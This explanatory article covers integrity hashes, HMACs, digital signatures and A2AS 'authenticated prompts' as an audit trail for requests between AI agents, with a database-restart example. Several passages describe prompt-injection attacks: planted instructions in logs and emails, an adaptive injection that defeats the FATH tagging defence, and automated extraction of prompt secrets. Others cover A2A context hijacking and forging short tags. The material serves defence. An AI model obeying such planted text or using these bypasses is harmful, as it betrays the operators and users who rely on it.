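# Integrity hashes and authenticated prompts as an audit trail for requests between AI agents

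## What hashes, authentication codes and signatures prove

An audit trail records what happened in a computer system and who made it happen, so that people can reconstruct events later. AI agents make this harder because they increasingly send work to one another. A person gives one instruction, an agent splits it up, a second agent asks a third to act, and the person may see none of the messages in between. If something goes wrong, an investigator wants to know which agent asked for what, on whose behalf, and whether anyone has since altered the message or the log. The hash, the message authentication code and the digital signature are the three basic cryptographic tools for answering these questions. All three are well understood and take little computing power, but they prove less than the word "authenticated" suggests.

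### A request to restart a database

An engineer at an online shop tells an orchestrating agent, which divides work among other agents, to keep the shop's site running. The orchestrating agent assigns a monitoring agent to read the server logs. The monitoring agent finds that the orders database has stopped responding and asks a recovery agent to restart it. The recovery agent does so, and the site comes back. No attacker is involved. This division of labour is realistic. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a proposed security framework for AI agents, describes organisations in which some agents track system health and analyse incidents while others carry out repairs by changing the systems. An agent that makes repairs needs privileged access, which gives an attacker a reason to forge requests to it.

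An agent here is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools or other agents. The model only produces text. The runtime is the ordinary code around it that builds the prompts, calls the tools, holds the keys and sends the messages. When the monitoring agent asks for a restart, its model writes a few words and its runtime turns them into an inter-agent request, a message in which one agent asks another to do something. Because the runtime does all the cryptography, a tag on the request shows that a certain piece of code processed it, but not why the model wrote the text.

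The context window is the text a model reads at one time. The monitoring agent's context window holds both the orchestrating agent's instructions and the log lines, with no firm boundary between them. Prompt injection exploits this by putting instructions in text that the model reads as data, and the model follows them. An attacker can type such instructions into a chat box or hide them in a document or web page that the agent will read later. Neelou and colleagues consider the weakness inherent in how language models work, and do not expect any design to remove it fully. Server logs can also contain planted instructions, in which case the monitoring agent might send a harmful request whose tags are all valid.

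### Hashes

Call the restart request m1. A hash function takes m1, whatever its length, and returns a short value of fixed length, h1. The same bytes always give the same value. If someone changes "orders database" to "payments database", the altered message m2 gives a different value, h2, which bears no visible relation to h1. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues for federal agencies, lists two properties that an approved hash function should have. Nobody should be able to find an input that produces an output fixed in advance, and nobody should be able to find any two inputs that produce the same output. ("Able" means with any realistic amount of computing; such pairs of inputs do exist.)

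A hash works well for detecting accidental changes to a message. Suppose the monitoring agent's runtime sends m1 along with its hash, h1. The recovery agent's runtime hashes the message it receives and compares the result with h1. If a faulty connection has garbled a character, the two values differ and the runtime can ask for the message again.

A hash sent with a message does not protect against an attacker who can alter messages in transit. The hash function is public and uses no secret, so the attacker can replace m1 with m2, compute its hash h2, and send the two together. The recovery agent's runtime then hashes m2 and gets h2, which shows only that the message and the hash belong together.

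A hash can reveal an attacker's changes only if the checker gets it through a channel the attacker cannot alter. If the monitoring agent's runtime had stored h1 in a separate system before sending the request, anyone could later compare it with the hash of the received request and see the substitution. Logs use hashes in this way, most often in a hash chain, where each entry includes the hash of the previous one.

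Storing only the hash of a short request is also a weak way to keep the request confidential. A hash cannot be reversed directly, but restart requests use a small set of likely phrases, so someone who holds h1 can hash a few thousand of them until one matches.

### Message authentication codes

The attacker succeeded because computing h2 required no secret. A message authentication code, or MAC, adds one. The two runtimes share a secret key K, and the sender computes a tag t1 from K and m1. The recovery agent's runtime recomputes the tag from K and the message it received, and accepts the request only if the two tags match. An attacker without K can still write m2 but cannot compute a valid tag for it.

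The obvious recipe is to hash the key followed by the message, and with many common hash functions it is unsafe. An attacker who has seen t1 and knows how long the key and message are can carry on hashing from the point where the sender stopped. The result is a correct tag for m1 with some filler and extra text on the end, which might read "and delete the backups". The usual construction, which Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, set out, avoids this by hashing twice:

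t1 = H( (K ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m1 ) )

Here H is the hash function, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and ipad and opad are fixed public constants. The runtime pads K with zeros to the hash function's block length. It combines the padded key with ipad, appends the request and hashes the result. Then it combines the padded key with opad, appends the inner hash and hashes again. The outer hash hides the inner one, so the attacker cannot continue the hash computation from it.

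HMAC has held up well partly because an attacker needs tags computed by someone who holds the key. A brute-force attack on a plain hash function with a 128-bit output takes about 2^64 operations, which attackers can run on their own machines. Attacking HMAC built on the same function requires correct tags on about 2^64 messages. Krawczyk and colleagues estimated that this would take 250,000 years on a continuous one-gigabit link. The practical risks lie with the key. Krawczyk and colleagues recommend a random key at least as long as the hash output, which its holders keep secret and replace periodically. A system that shortens its tags should keep at least half the hash output, and no fewer than 80 bits.

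To the recovery agent, t1 is good evidence that the monitoring agent produced m1, because only the two of them hold K and the recovery agent's runtime did not write m1. An auditor cannot rule out that the recovery agent's runtime computed t1, so to an auditor the tag shows only that one of the two produced the request. If different companies run the two agents and the restart loses a day's orders, each company can claim that the other made up the message. The auditor also needs a copy of K to check t1, and could use that copy to create tags. Sharing one key among a dozen agents is convenient, but then any of the twelve could have produced the request. An operator can narrow the possibilities by keeping the recovery side's copy of K in hardware that will check tags but not create them, though the auditor then has to trust whoever set up the hardware.

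### Digital signatures

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The monitoring agent's runtime keeps the private key secret and publishes the matching public key. To sign the request, it hashes m1 to h1, then uses the signature algorithm with h1 and the private key to produce a signature, s1. (One widely used family, EdDSA, takes the message directly, without a separate hashing step.) The recovery agent's runtime receives m1 and s1, recomputes h1 from m1, and checks s1 against it using the public key. The check succeeds only if the signature matches both the message and the key, so it fails if m2 arrives with s1 attached.

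Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot use that key to create one, so a signature can convince a third party. The recovery agent's operator can give m1 and s1 to an auditor, a court or an insurer, and the monitoring agent's operator cannot plausibly claim that the recovery agent wrote the request. This property is called non-repudiation, but the name overstates the guarantee, because an operator can still claim that somebody stole the private key or that whoever generated the key pair kept a copy.

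This depends on two conditions. First, the hash function must make it infeasible to find a harmless request and a harmful one with the same hash. Otherwise, a signature on the first would also fit the second, and an investigator could not tell which one the agent had signed. Second, the key must belong to its claimed owner. NIST distinguishes verifying a signature, which is the arithmetic, from validating it, which also requires assurance that the public key is valid and that the claimed signatory owns the key pair and holds the private key. Without that assurance, as NIST notes, anyone could generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A rogue program could claim to be the monitoring agent in the same way. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which an authority that both sides trust signs a statement binding a public key to its owner.

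A validated signature shows which key holder sent the message, but not who caused the outcome. NIST also warns that following its standard does not make a particular implementation or the system around it secure.

### How long the proof lasts

An audit trail may have to convince someone years after the event, and a signature is only as reliable as the algorithm behind it. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard (RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA) to resist a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, the agency's road map of 27 October 2026 lets federal users keep such algorithms at their own risk after 2030, rules them out after 2035, and sets an end-2031 deadline for signatures on the most important federal systems. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable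 cryptography* reports that on 3 December the agency promised a faster timetable but gave no dates. Today's signatures remain usable, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that three US government offices, including the National Security Agency, judged that recent AI discoveries pose no immediate and widespread threat to cryptographic systems.

The main replacement is ML-DSA, a signature scheme whose security depends on how hard it is to solve problems about lattices (grids of points in many dimensions). On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems, which an internal Claude model discovered. Biometric Update reports that a panel of 21 cryptographers found the algorithm needs more computing than known attacks at the sizes ML-DSA uses. Builders who want to avoid lattices can use SLH-DSA, whose security depends only on hash functions.

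Both take up more space than EdDSA signatures. Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* lists 64 bytes for a signature in Ed25519, a common form of EdDSA, against 2,420 for ML-DSA-44 and 7,856 for one variant of SLH-DSA. For a million requests, the signatures alone would take up about 64 megabytes, 2.4 gigabytes and 7.9 gigabytes respectively, which seems manageable for a log. MACs largely avoid the problem because the road map does not require agencies to replace approved shared-key methods of at least 128-bit strength.

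Krawczyk and colleagues observe that breaking an authentication scheme, unlike breaking encryption, does no harm to information authenticated in the past. This holds for a recipient who checked the message when it arrived, but it offers less reassurance to an auditor who first sees the record after the break, because by then a forger could write a new request, date it 2026 and give it a valid signature. The auditor would need separate evidence that the record existed before the break.

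### Five questions about a request

Someone who has to rely on the restart request usually wants to know five things about it. It helps to keep these separate, because a good answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to the next.

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the message? | A MAC or a signature. A plain hash does so only if it reaches the checker by a route the attacker cannot touch. |
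| Who sent it? | A signature, together with proof of who owns the key. A MAC narrows the answer to the holders of the shared key. |
| Is it fresh? | A time or a one-time number inside the tagged content, and a checker that remembers what it has already accepted. |
| Did the sender have permission? | A rule or grant of authority that code checks. A signature can protect the grant from alteration. |
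| Is it true and wise? | No cryptographic tool. |

A signature stays valid when a message is resent, so freshness needs a separate check. In a replay, someone could copy m1 and s1 on the night of the outage and send them again at noon the next day, when the shop is busy. The signature would still be valid and correctly identify the original sender, but the database would go down during trading.

Permission depends on facts outside the message. The monitoring agent may hold a valid key and still have no right to order restarts. Somebody has to decide whether the engineer's instruction to keep the site running allows taking a database down for a minute, and write that decision as a rule the recovery agent's runtime can apply.

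The last row of the table stays empty for a different reason. Suppose the request also says that the database has stopped responding. A signature shows that the monitoring agent's runtime sent this statement, but not that the statement is true. The recovery agent can check by trying to connect to the database. Whether a restart is wise may depend on something that no message mentions, such as a half-finished backup. A better algorithm or a longer key can't settle either question, but independent measurements can help, as can a person with the authority to refuse the restart.

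### Stopping an action and proving it later

Before the restart, the recovery agent's runtime can check the tag on the request and refuse to call the restart tool if the check fails. After that decision, the runtime has no further use for the tag. Months later, an investigator can check the same tag to establish what the monitoring agent asked for, but only if somebody kept the exact bytes of m1, the signature s1, the public key, and evidence showing that the key belonged to the monitoring agent that night.

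Rejecting forged requests and keeping evidence for an audit are separate tasks, and a system can do one without the other. If the recovery agent's runtime checks every request and then discards the signatures, it blocks forgeries but leaves its operator with nothing to show an auditor. If it stores the signatures without checking them, it will carry out a forged request, although the stored signature will later show that the request was forged. A MAC is enough to keep forged requests out between two agents under one operator, and it is simpler to run than a signature scheme. If the parties may later disagree about a request, it needs a signature.

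Even a well-kept signature covers only the request. It does not show that the recovery agent received m1 or that the restart took place. An investigator needs a signed record from the recovery agent or the database for that. Signatures also don't reveal whether requests are missing from the log. If the recovery agent's operator keeps the only copy, they cannot forge a request from the monitoring agent without the monitoring agent's private key, but they can delete one unnoticed.

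## Putting integrity hashes on prompts

A2AS, the framework behind the example of the monitoring and recovery agents, applies these tools to the text a model reads. In A2AS, the tag on a prompt is called an integrity hash, and a prompt with one is called an authenticated prompt. Neelou and colleagues present auditing as one of the main uses of these tags in version 1.0 of the framework (September 2025), but they leave nearly all the cryptographic choices to whoever builds the system.

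### One of five controls

Authenticated prompts are one of five controls in A2AS, and they let code check an input's origin and integrity before a model reads it. Behaviour certificates list the tools, files and commands that an agent may use, and code enforces the list. Security boundaries are tags around outside text that help the model distinguish it from instructions. In-context defences are standing warnings in the context window not to trust anything inside those tags. Codified policies are rules for a particular application, such as a ban on processing confidential emails, also placed in the context window. The last three controls work only to the extent that the model complies with them.

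The runtime computes an integrity hash from a prompt's origin, content and metadata. For the restart request, these might be the monitoring agent's name, the request's text and a request number. Neelou and colleagues also mention the policy in force as a possible input, which would help an investigator find out what rules applied that night. The runtime then wraps the prompt in a pair of tags that include the hash. In their example, a user's request for a weekly email report sits between two tags that both contain the characters 7c3d0c6d.

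If the hash is valid, the system may record only the prompt's metadata for auditing. If the hash is corrupted, the system can reject the prompt and log the full request for investigators. This is a sensible way to study forgeries but a poor way to study genuine requests that turn out to be harmful, because an auditor would need their full text too.

Neelou and colleagues propose putting an integrity hash on each request between agents, to support attribution and incident response. If agents share a key, the hash alone cannot identify the sender. Linking the hash to an organisation's identity records would help, but A2AS includes this only as an optional extension. An investigator may also want to know which email led an agent to run a particular database query, and separate hashes on the email and the query do not connect the two. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) uses the name "authenticated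 prompts" for a different design, in which each prompt carries its lineage.

### What the framework leaves open

Neelou and colleagues compare authenticated prompts to HMAC-based request signing, a common way to protect the interfaces between programs, which suggests that A2AS tags should also use a secret key. However, the framework doesn't specify an algorithm, a procedure for creating, sharing or replacing keys, or a rule for detecting replays. Two companies could therefore both follow it and still be unable to check each other's tags.

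An email from a stranger arrives without a tag, so the agent's own runtime has to add one on arrival. That tag can show only that the text has not changed since then, although Wallarm, a security company that helped to develop A2AS, describes the framework as a way to authenticate and verify every instruction an agent sees. In one of the printed A2AS examples, a batch of emails inside tags with an integrity hash includes a planted instruction to forward something to an attacker's address. The model leaves that instruction out of its report. The in-context defence explains this result, since the hash would be just as valid if the model had obeyed.

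Neelou and colleagues report no experiment on authenticated prompts, and they list benchmarks for context protection as future work.

### How much an eight-digit tag proves

The printed tags have eight hexadecimal digits, or 32 bits, which gives about 4.3 billion possible values. They may only be placeholders or short forms of longer values. One tag, 1bfa2466, appears on two tool responses whose visible text differs, although both texts contain gaps. Still, a builder who copies the example will get a 32-bit tag.

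With N possible tags and n different prompts, the chance that at least two prompts share a tag is roughly

1 − e^(−n² / 2N)

With 32-bit tags, the chance that at least two prompts share a tag reaches 50% at about 77,000 prompts, which a busy group of agents could send in a day. A log of a million prompts would contain about 116 matching pairs on average. These accidental matches are mostly a nuisance. They mean a tag can't be a request's only identifier, because a search for one tag may return two requests.

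Protection against an outside forger depends mainly on whether the tag uses a key. A plain hash would not stop the forger, whatever its length. If the runtime uses HMAC and the forger does not have the key, the forger has to guess the tag and send each guess to the checker. At 1,000 guesses a second, finding the 32-bit tag for one request would take about 25 days on average and cause some two billion rejections. If the checker blocks a sender after ten failures, the forger's chance of success is about 1 in 430 million. A 32-bit tag can therefore keep outsiders out if the checker limits guesses, although it is far shorter than the 80-bit minimum that HMAC's designers recommend. A forger who has stolen the key can compute a valid tag of any length at the first attempt.

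An operator who wants to change a record later has a big advantage over the outsider, because the operator holds the key and can test guesses in private. Suppose the restart lost a day's orders, and the monitoring agent's operator wants to make it look as if the agent asked only for a status check. The recovery agent's operator has a copy of the tag, so the false request must produce the same tag. The monitoring agent's operator writes the false request with 35 places where either of two wordings will do, such as "database" or "DB", which gives about 34 billion versions. On average, one in every 4.3 billion will have the right tag. A good desktop machine can realistically test ten million versions a second, so it would need about seven minutes to find one.

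Cheating is even easier with planning. Before sending anything, the operator can prepare 200,000 versions of a harmless request and 200,000 of a harmful one, and look for one of each that share a tag. Such a pair almost certainly exists, and the search takes well under a second. The operator can then send one request and later produce the other. Even if the recovery agent's operator has kept the original text, an auditor would have two texts that match the tag.

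Neither search is feasible against the full 256-bit output of HMAC-SHA256 (HMAC built on the SHA-256 hash function). The tag protects the record only if someone other than the operator holds a copy, because an operator who controls the only copy can write a new request and compute a new tag for it. Neelou and colleagues note that tags in the context window add to token use, the amount of text the model has to process. A reasonable compromise is to show the model a short label and keep the full tag in the log.

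### Asking the model to respect the tag

Code can check a tag by recomputing it, but a model can't tell just by reading whether the correct tag is 7c3d0c6d or 7c3d0c6e. To check the tag without running code, the model would need the key in its context window and would have to work through the HMAC calculation in text. Putting the key there would be a mistake, because an attacker could extract it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adapted its attempts to the model's responses and got Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reveal every secret in their prompts with their default safety settings on.

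*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early defence that gives the model a less demanding job. It uses HMAC to create five new tags for each query. Two mark the user's instructions and the outside text. The other three mark the model's reasoning, its answer to the user and its response to anything else. The prompt tells the model to sort its output under these three tags and includes worked examples. Code then passes on only the text tagged as the answer to the user.

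Unusually, the runtime computes its HMAC tags from changing state information rather than from the prompt's text, so altering the prompt would not invalidate them. The tags work more like one-time passwords, which an attacker cannot know when planting an instruction. This may help block injections, but it gives an auditor no evidence of what anyone asked for.

The first results looked good. With GPT-3.5, standard attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time, and attacks by someone who knew the defence's design never succeeded. With Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, the informed attacker succeeded in 26% to 34% of cases depending on the task, compared with 60% to 98% without a defence. Wang and colleagues also tested the defence with parts removed. On GPT-3.5, the informed attacker succeeded in 6% to 18% of cases without the tags and in 34% to 56% without the instructions on how to sort the output,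 so most of the protection seems to have come from the model following instructions.

An attacker can exploit that dependence. In *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that FATH still worked well against standard attacks on newer models, cutting the success rate from 69% to 3% on DeepSeek-Chat and to zero on GPT-5-Chat. They then wrote an attack aimed at FATH. In the planted text, they told the model to put the attacker's answer inside the authorised tag even if it noticed an injection, and to leave a harmless note in the unauthorised one. On question-answering tasks, this worked 54% of the time with GPT-5-Chat and 49% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attacker did not need to know the tag, because the model copied the genuine one around the attacker's text. Weng and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, but the weakness follows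 from FATH's design.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides evidence about why models are bad at respecting tags. It measured how models internally represent the source of a text, and found that this representation depends largely on how the text sounds, even when the tag indicates a different source. An attacker who writes in the style of a trusted speaker may therefore not need to forge a tag.

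### Checking the tag in code

*Prompt Fencing*, a design by Peh (2025), splits the work between code and the model. The runtime signs each segment of a prompt together with its type, source, time and trust rating. A gateway, a program between the application and the model, verifies the signatures and rejects the whole prompt if any one fails. The model then has to treat the segments according to their ratings. Signing and checking took about 2.2 milliseconds per request, a tiny fraction of the model's response time.

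Peh reports that fencing cut successful injections against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 260 out of 300 to none. This is little evidence about the signatures, because the fenced prompts also told the model never to follow instructions in untrusted segments, and Peh did not test those instructions and markers without signatures. The attacks were also of one basic kind and did not adapt to the defence. In a separate test of the cryptography, Peh planted a fake "trusted" segment with an invalid signature, and the gateway rejected the prompt before it reached the model. That was a single case, but any correct signature check would give the same result.

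Code can also check the model's output, which matters more when an agent can act. In Weng and colleagues' proposed system, a person signs a fixed sequence of instructions in advance. Code releases them one at a time and allows a tool call only if the tool and its arguments fit the current instruction. In one test, Llama 3 8B was as easy to fool as before and tried to call the attacker's chosen tool in 76% of cases, but the code blocked every attempt.

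This protection lowered the average utility score from 49% to 40.5% on 30 simulated office tasks with no attack under way. Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended agents that choose their tools and arguments freely as they go. The engineer's instruction to keep the shop's site running is open-ended in this way, so somebody would first have to turn it into a list of permitted steps.

Builders who adopt A2AS have to make these choices for themselves. A developer has proposed an A2AS plug-in for Higress, Alibaba's open-source gateway, that settles the choice of algorithm by offering two modes. The simple mode checks an HMAC-SHA256 tag, and the fuller mode follows RFC 9421, an internet standard for signing web requests. In both modes, the gateway's code performs the check. RFC 9421 also allows digital signatures, so it is better for records that an outside auditor may have to judge. Higress' *Plugin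 Marketplace* notes that developers can build custom plug-ins, so an operator could run one like this without waiting for the project to adopt it.

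## Choosing what a signed request must contain

A signature protects only the bytes that go into it. If the monitoring agent's runtime signs only the words "restart the orders database", an attacker cannot change those words but can still send them to a different agent or resend them a week later. The builder therefore has to decide which facts about the request to sign.

### Nine fields

For the restart request, nine fields seem worth including. Each one closes off a particular attack or settles a particular dispute.

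| Field | In the restart request | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The monitoring agent | An investigator has to infer the sender from the key. If the operator later gives that key to another agent, either could be the sender. |
| Recipient | The recovery agent for the live site | Someone forwards a genuine request meant for the test system, and the live database restarts. |
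| Task | Task 4471 | The sender hears nothing back and signs the request again. The recovery agent treats the retry as a second order. |
| Content | Restart the orders database | An attacker changes which database to restart, and the signature still verifies. |
| Hash of the parent request | The hash of the orchestrating agent's assignment | After the incident, the monitoring agent's operator points to a different instruction as the reason for the restart. |
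| Time of signing | 02:14:05 UTC | The two operators disagree about whether the request came before or after the outage began. |
| Expiry | 02:16:05 UTC | The request sits in a slow queue overnight and takes effect during trading. |
| Nonce or sequence number | A random 128-bit number | A second copy, sent a minute later, restarts the database again. |
| Key identifier | The monitoring agent's November key | An auditor checks an old request against a newer key and wrongly concludes that it is a forgery. |

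A nonce is a number that the sender uses only once. If the monitoring agent's runtime signs a retry, the retry gets a new nonce but keeps its task number, so the recovery agent can recognise work it has already done.

The fields are only useful if code checks them. For example, the recipient field has no effect unless the recovery agent's runtime compares it with the agent's own name. The signing time is only the sender's claim, so the runtime should also log the arrival time by its own clock. The parent hash links the request to one earlier message, and tracing these links through several agents requires additional mechanisms.

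### One agreed byte sequence

Suppose the monitoring agent's runtime signs the request's text followed directly by its number. The text "restart db1" with the number "2" gives `restart db12`. The text "restart db" with the number "12" gives the same bytes, so the same signature is valid for both requests. An attacker who can alter messages in transit can therefore move the boundary between the two fields. If the recovery agent takes "db" to mean every database, the attacker can turn a request to restart one database into a request to restart all of them.

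Prefixing each field with its length removes the ambiguity. So does JSON, a common text format that labels every field, but JSON allows the same request to be written as many different byte sequences. If two libraries order the fields differently, or one adds spaces, the signature check fails even though nobody has changed the request's content.

The remedy is a canonical form, the one agreed byte sequence for a message. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define one for JSON, also known as RFC 8785. The runtime removes the spaces between elements, sorts the field names alphabetically at every level, and writes numbers and special characters in one fixed way. It leaves the order of lists alone. Both `{"target": "orders-db", "action": "restart"}` and the same fields in reverse order become:

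`{"action":"restart","target":"orders-db"}`

The sender signs these bytes, and the receiver rebuilds them from the message before checking the signature. The message can be sent as ordinary, readable JSON.

Some of the rules in RFC 8785 prevent attacks. It forbids two fields with the same name in one object, because a message could otherwise list the action first as "status" and then as "restart". A checker that reads the first value would approve the message, but a tool that reads the last would restart the database. RFC 8785 treats numbers as double-precision values, which cannot represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. The task numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 come out identical, so a signature on one is also valid for the other. Rundgren and colleagues tell builders to write such numbers as text.

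Most mistakes with canonical form are less dangerous because they only make a genuine request fail. If a library reads the time 02:14:05Z and writes it back as 02:14:05.000Z, the bytes change and the signature no longer matches. Accented letters can cause the same failure, because Unicode can often encode the same letter in two ways that look identical on screen, and RFC 8785 deliberately leaves both unchanged.

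A builder can avoid most of this by signing the exact bytes and sending them unchanged. JSON Web Signature (JWS), a widely used format, encodes the signed content as a block of letters and digits that software is unlikely to reformat, but nobody can read that content in a log without decoding it first. With either approach, the receiver should keep the message exactly as it arrived, since an auditor may have to repeat the check years later with different software.

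### Replaying yesterday's restart

Suppose the monitoring agent's runtime signed the restart request at 02:14:05 on Tuesday. Someone then finds a copy in a backup of the message queue and replays it at noon on Wednesday. The recipient, key, signature and permission all pass their checks, and the request fails only because it expired almost 34 hours earlier.

If the attacker had sent the copy at 02:15 on Tuesday, it would also have passed the expiry check. The recovery agent's runtime could then have detected the copy only by checking its nonce against a record of those already accepted.

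| Method | What the receiver has to keep | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time and expiry | No record of past requests, but a reasonably accurate clock | Any number of copies get through before the expiry time. A wrong clock rejects genuine requests or lets old ones in. |
| Nonce | Every accepted nonce, until the request it came with expires | A receiver that loses its list accepts repeats. So do two receivers that do not share one. |
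| Sequence number | The highest number accepted from each sender | A request that overtakes an earlier one on the way causes the receiver to refuse the earlier one. A sender restored from a backup reuses old numbers and locks itself out. |

Times and nonces work well together because the expiry time limits how long the receiver has to remember each nonce. If a recovery agent accepts 50 requests a second, each valid for two minutes, and allows another 30 seconds for clock differences, it has to remember 7,500 nonces, or about 120 kilobytes. Without expiry times, the list would grow by about 25 gigabytes a year. If the agent restarts and loses its list, it can safely refuse everything signed before the restart, again allowing for clock differences.

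Sequence numbers need the least storage, and they help auditors notice when a request may be missing, such as when the numbers jump from 41 to 43. They suit a single sender and a single receiver with a reliable connection. Agents that run as several copies behind a shared queue will probably find nonces easier.

### Protecting the connection or the message

TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, protects messages as they cross a network. With mutual TLS, both programs present certificates, so the recovery agent's runtime knows which program is at the other end of the connection. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) notes that these guarantees cover only one connection. Many companies place a gateway in front of their programs. The gateway ends the TLS connection, reads the request and opens a new connection to the program behind it. A faulty or compromised gateway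 can alter the request before forwarding it, and the recovery agent sees only the gateway's certificate.

Queues create a similar gap that lasts longer. *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that transport encryption stops protecting a message once it reaches a queue. Anyone with write access to the queue could change "orders" to "payments" before the recovery agent picks the message up.

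Mutual TLS also leaves little evidence. After the connection closes, the recovery agent's operator has only its own log entry to show that the monitoring agent was at the other end. A recording of the encrypted traffic would add little, because TLS protects the data with shared keys and so, like a MAC, cannot show an outsider which end wrote it. A message signature stays with the message, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Signed but Not Safe* that anyone with the public key can check it even after the message has passed through relays, queues and logs.

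Signed requests still need TLS, because a signature does not keep the request confidential. AWS considers TLS plus ordinary login credentials sufficient when agents in one trust zone talk to each other directly, and recommends adding signatures when messages cross trust boundaries, contain sensitive data or pass through other services. That rule is sensible for keeping out forgeries, but an operator who expects to have to prove something to an outsider later should sign direct requests too.

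### Signing a web request

RFC 9421, edited by Backman and colleagues, is a standard for signing ordinary web requests. Its main difficulty is that gateways may legitimately change a request on the way. They may reorder headers (the labelled lines that come before the body), add new ones, or convert the request to another version of HTTP, the web's message format. Any of these changes would invalidate a signature on the raw bytes.

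The sender lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, which can include the method (such as GET or POST), the address and any chosen headers. Sender and receiver each build a short text called the signature base from these parts, and the signature covers that text. The signature can also cover a creation time, an expiry time, a nonce and a key identifier, so the format has a place for most of the nine fields. An attacker can change anything not on the list without invalidating the signature.

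The standard has no way to sign the body directly, so the sender hashes the body, puts the hash in a header called Content-Digest and includes that header in the list of signed components. The receiver then has to check both that the signature is valid and that the body matches the hash. If it checks only the signature, an attacker can replace the body and leave the header unchanged.

It is easy to sign too little of a request between agents. In the web version of A2A, a widely used protocol for such requests, every ordinary message is sent by POST to an address ending in `/message:send`, and everything specific to the request is in the body. A signature on only the method and address would be equally valid for a status check and a restart.

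Backman and colleagues leave each application to specify which parts a signature must cover, how the receiver finds the key and which algorithms are acceptable. The two operators therefore need to agree on these points in writing before they rely on the standard. They also have to store the covered headers with the body, or nobody can check the signature later. If requests pass through a queue that keeps only the body, signing the JSON itself is simpler.

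### What A2A signs

Agents from different companies can use A2A (Agent2Agent) to find each other and hand over tasks. Google introduced A2A in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it. It is separate from the A2AS framework, despite the similar name.

An agent's operator publishes an agent card, a file with the agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows operators to sign these cards but does not require it. To sign a card, an operator must put it into RFC 8785 form and then sign it with JWS. The specification adds rules about empty values, since two programs could otherwise disagree about whether to include them. For example, the signed text includes an empty list of skills but omits an empty list of extensions.

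Checking agent cards is worthwhile because an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, redirecting requests to themselves. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, that the project's Python and JavaScript toolkits include functions for signing and checking cards. He also cautions that a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card. The client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

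A signed card does not protect the requests that follow. Chen and colleagues observed in November 2026 that A2A defines no integrity fields for messages, and the specification confirms this. A message has an identifier, a role, the content, optional task and context identifiers, and space for metadata. It has no standard field for a signature, a signing time, an expiry time or a recipient. The role shows only whether the message came from the client or the server. A2A identifies the client through TLS and login credentials sent with each request.

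Protection against replay is also optional. Agents may use the message identifier to spot duplicates, but someone who can alter an unsigned message can give it a new identifier. An auditor can't rely on A2A's task history either, because each agent decides which messages to keep in it.

A builder can add the missing fields through an A2A extension, which places extra data in the message's metadata. Under the specification, agents should ignore fields they do not recognise, so a recovery agent without the extension would carry out a request whose signature is wrong. The operator of an agent that supports the extension should mark it as required on the agent card. The agent must then return an error to clients that do not declare support. Its runtime should still reject any unsigned request, since a client can declare support and then leave the signature out.

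### Someone else's conversation

In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses that remain in A2A v1.0 even when every party follows the specification and turns on every optional safeguard, including card signing. They used language models to convert the specification into a map of 37 states and 76 possible transitions, searched the map for gaps and reviewed the results by hand. They confirmed 11 of the 17 candidate weaknesses.

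One of them involves the context identifier, which groups the messages and tasks of a single conversation. The specification does not tie a context to the client that started it. If another client with valid credentials obtains the identifier, it may be able to add a task to the conversation, receive answers based on the earlier messages and influence what happens next. In the shop's case, the recovery agent's model could read an outsider's message as background before handling a genuine request.

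Lotfi and colleagues demonstrated this in a formal model of the protocol, not on a running agent. The specification requires servers to check authorisation for every operation, so a careful implementation may already block the intruder. But it lets each agent define those checks and doesn't define who owns a context, so a builder could easily miss the problem.

Signing requests would not keep an intruder out of a context that another client opened, because the intruder has a valid key and signs its request under its own identity. The receiver's runtime has to record which client opened each context and reject any other client that the owner has not admitted. Lotfi and colleagues propose making this a protocol rule. They reported the weakness to A2A's maintainers, along with another in which the original requester's identity is lost when agents pass work along, and are working with them on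 changes to the specification.

### Checking a request on arrival

Rundgren and colleagues require a receiver to check a message's format, then the rules of the particular application, then the signature, and to stop as soon as anything fails. The recovery agent's runtime can extend that order for the restart request:

1. Save the message exactly as it arrived, with the arrival time. Then parse it strictly, and reject it if it is too large or repeats a field name.
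2. Confirm that all nine fields are present and that the recipient is this agent.
3. Find the key identifier in a list of trusted keys that the operator maintains. Confirm that the key belongs to the named sender, is still valid and uses a permitted algorithm. Do not fetch a key from an address that the message supplies.
4. Rebuild the canonical form and verify the signature.
5. Compare the times with the local clock. Reject a request that has expired, claims to come from the future or allows itself more than the agreed two minutes.
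6. Look up the nonce and, if it is new, store it in the same operation, so that two copies arriving together cannot both get through.
7. Check that the sender may order this action, that it has a right to use any context it names, and that the task is not already complete.
8. Only now give the request to the model or call the restart tool, and record the result.

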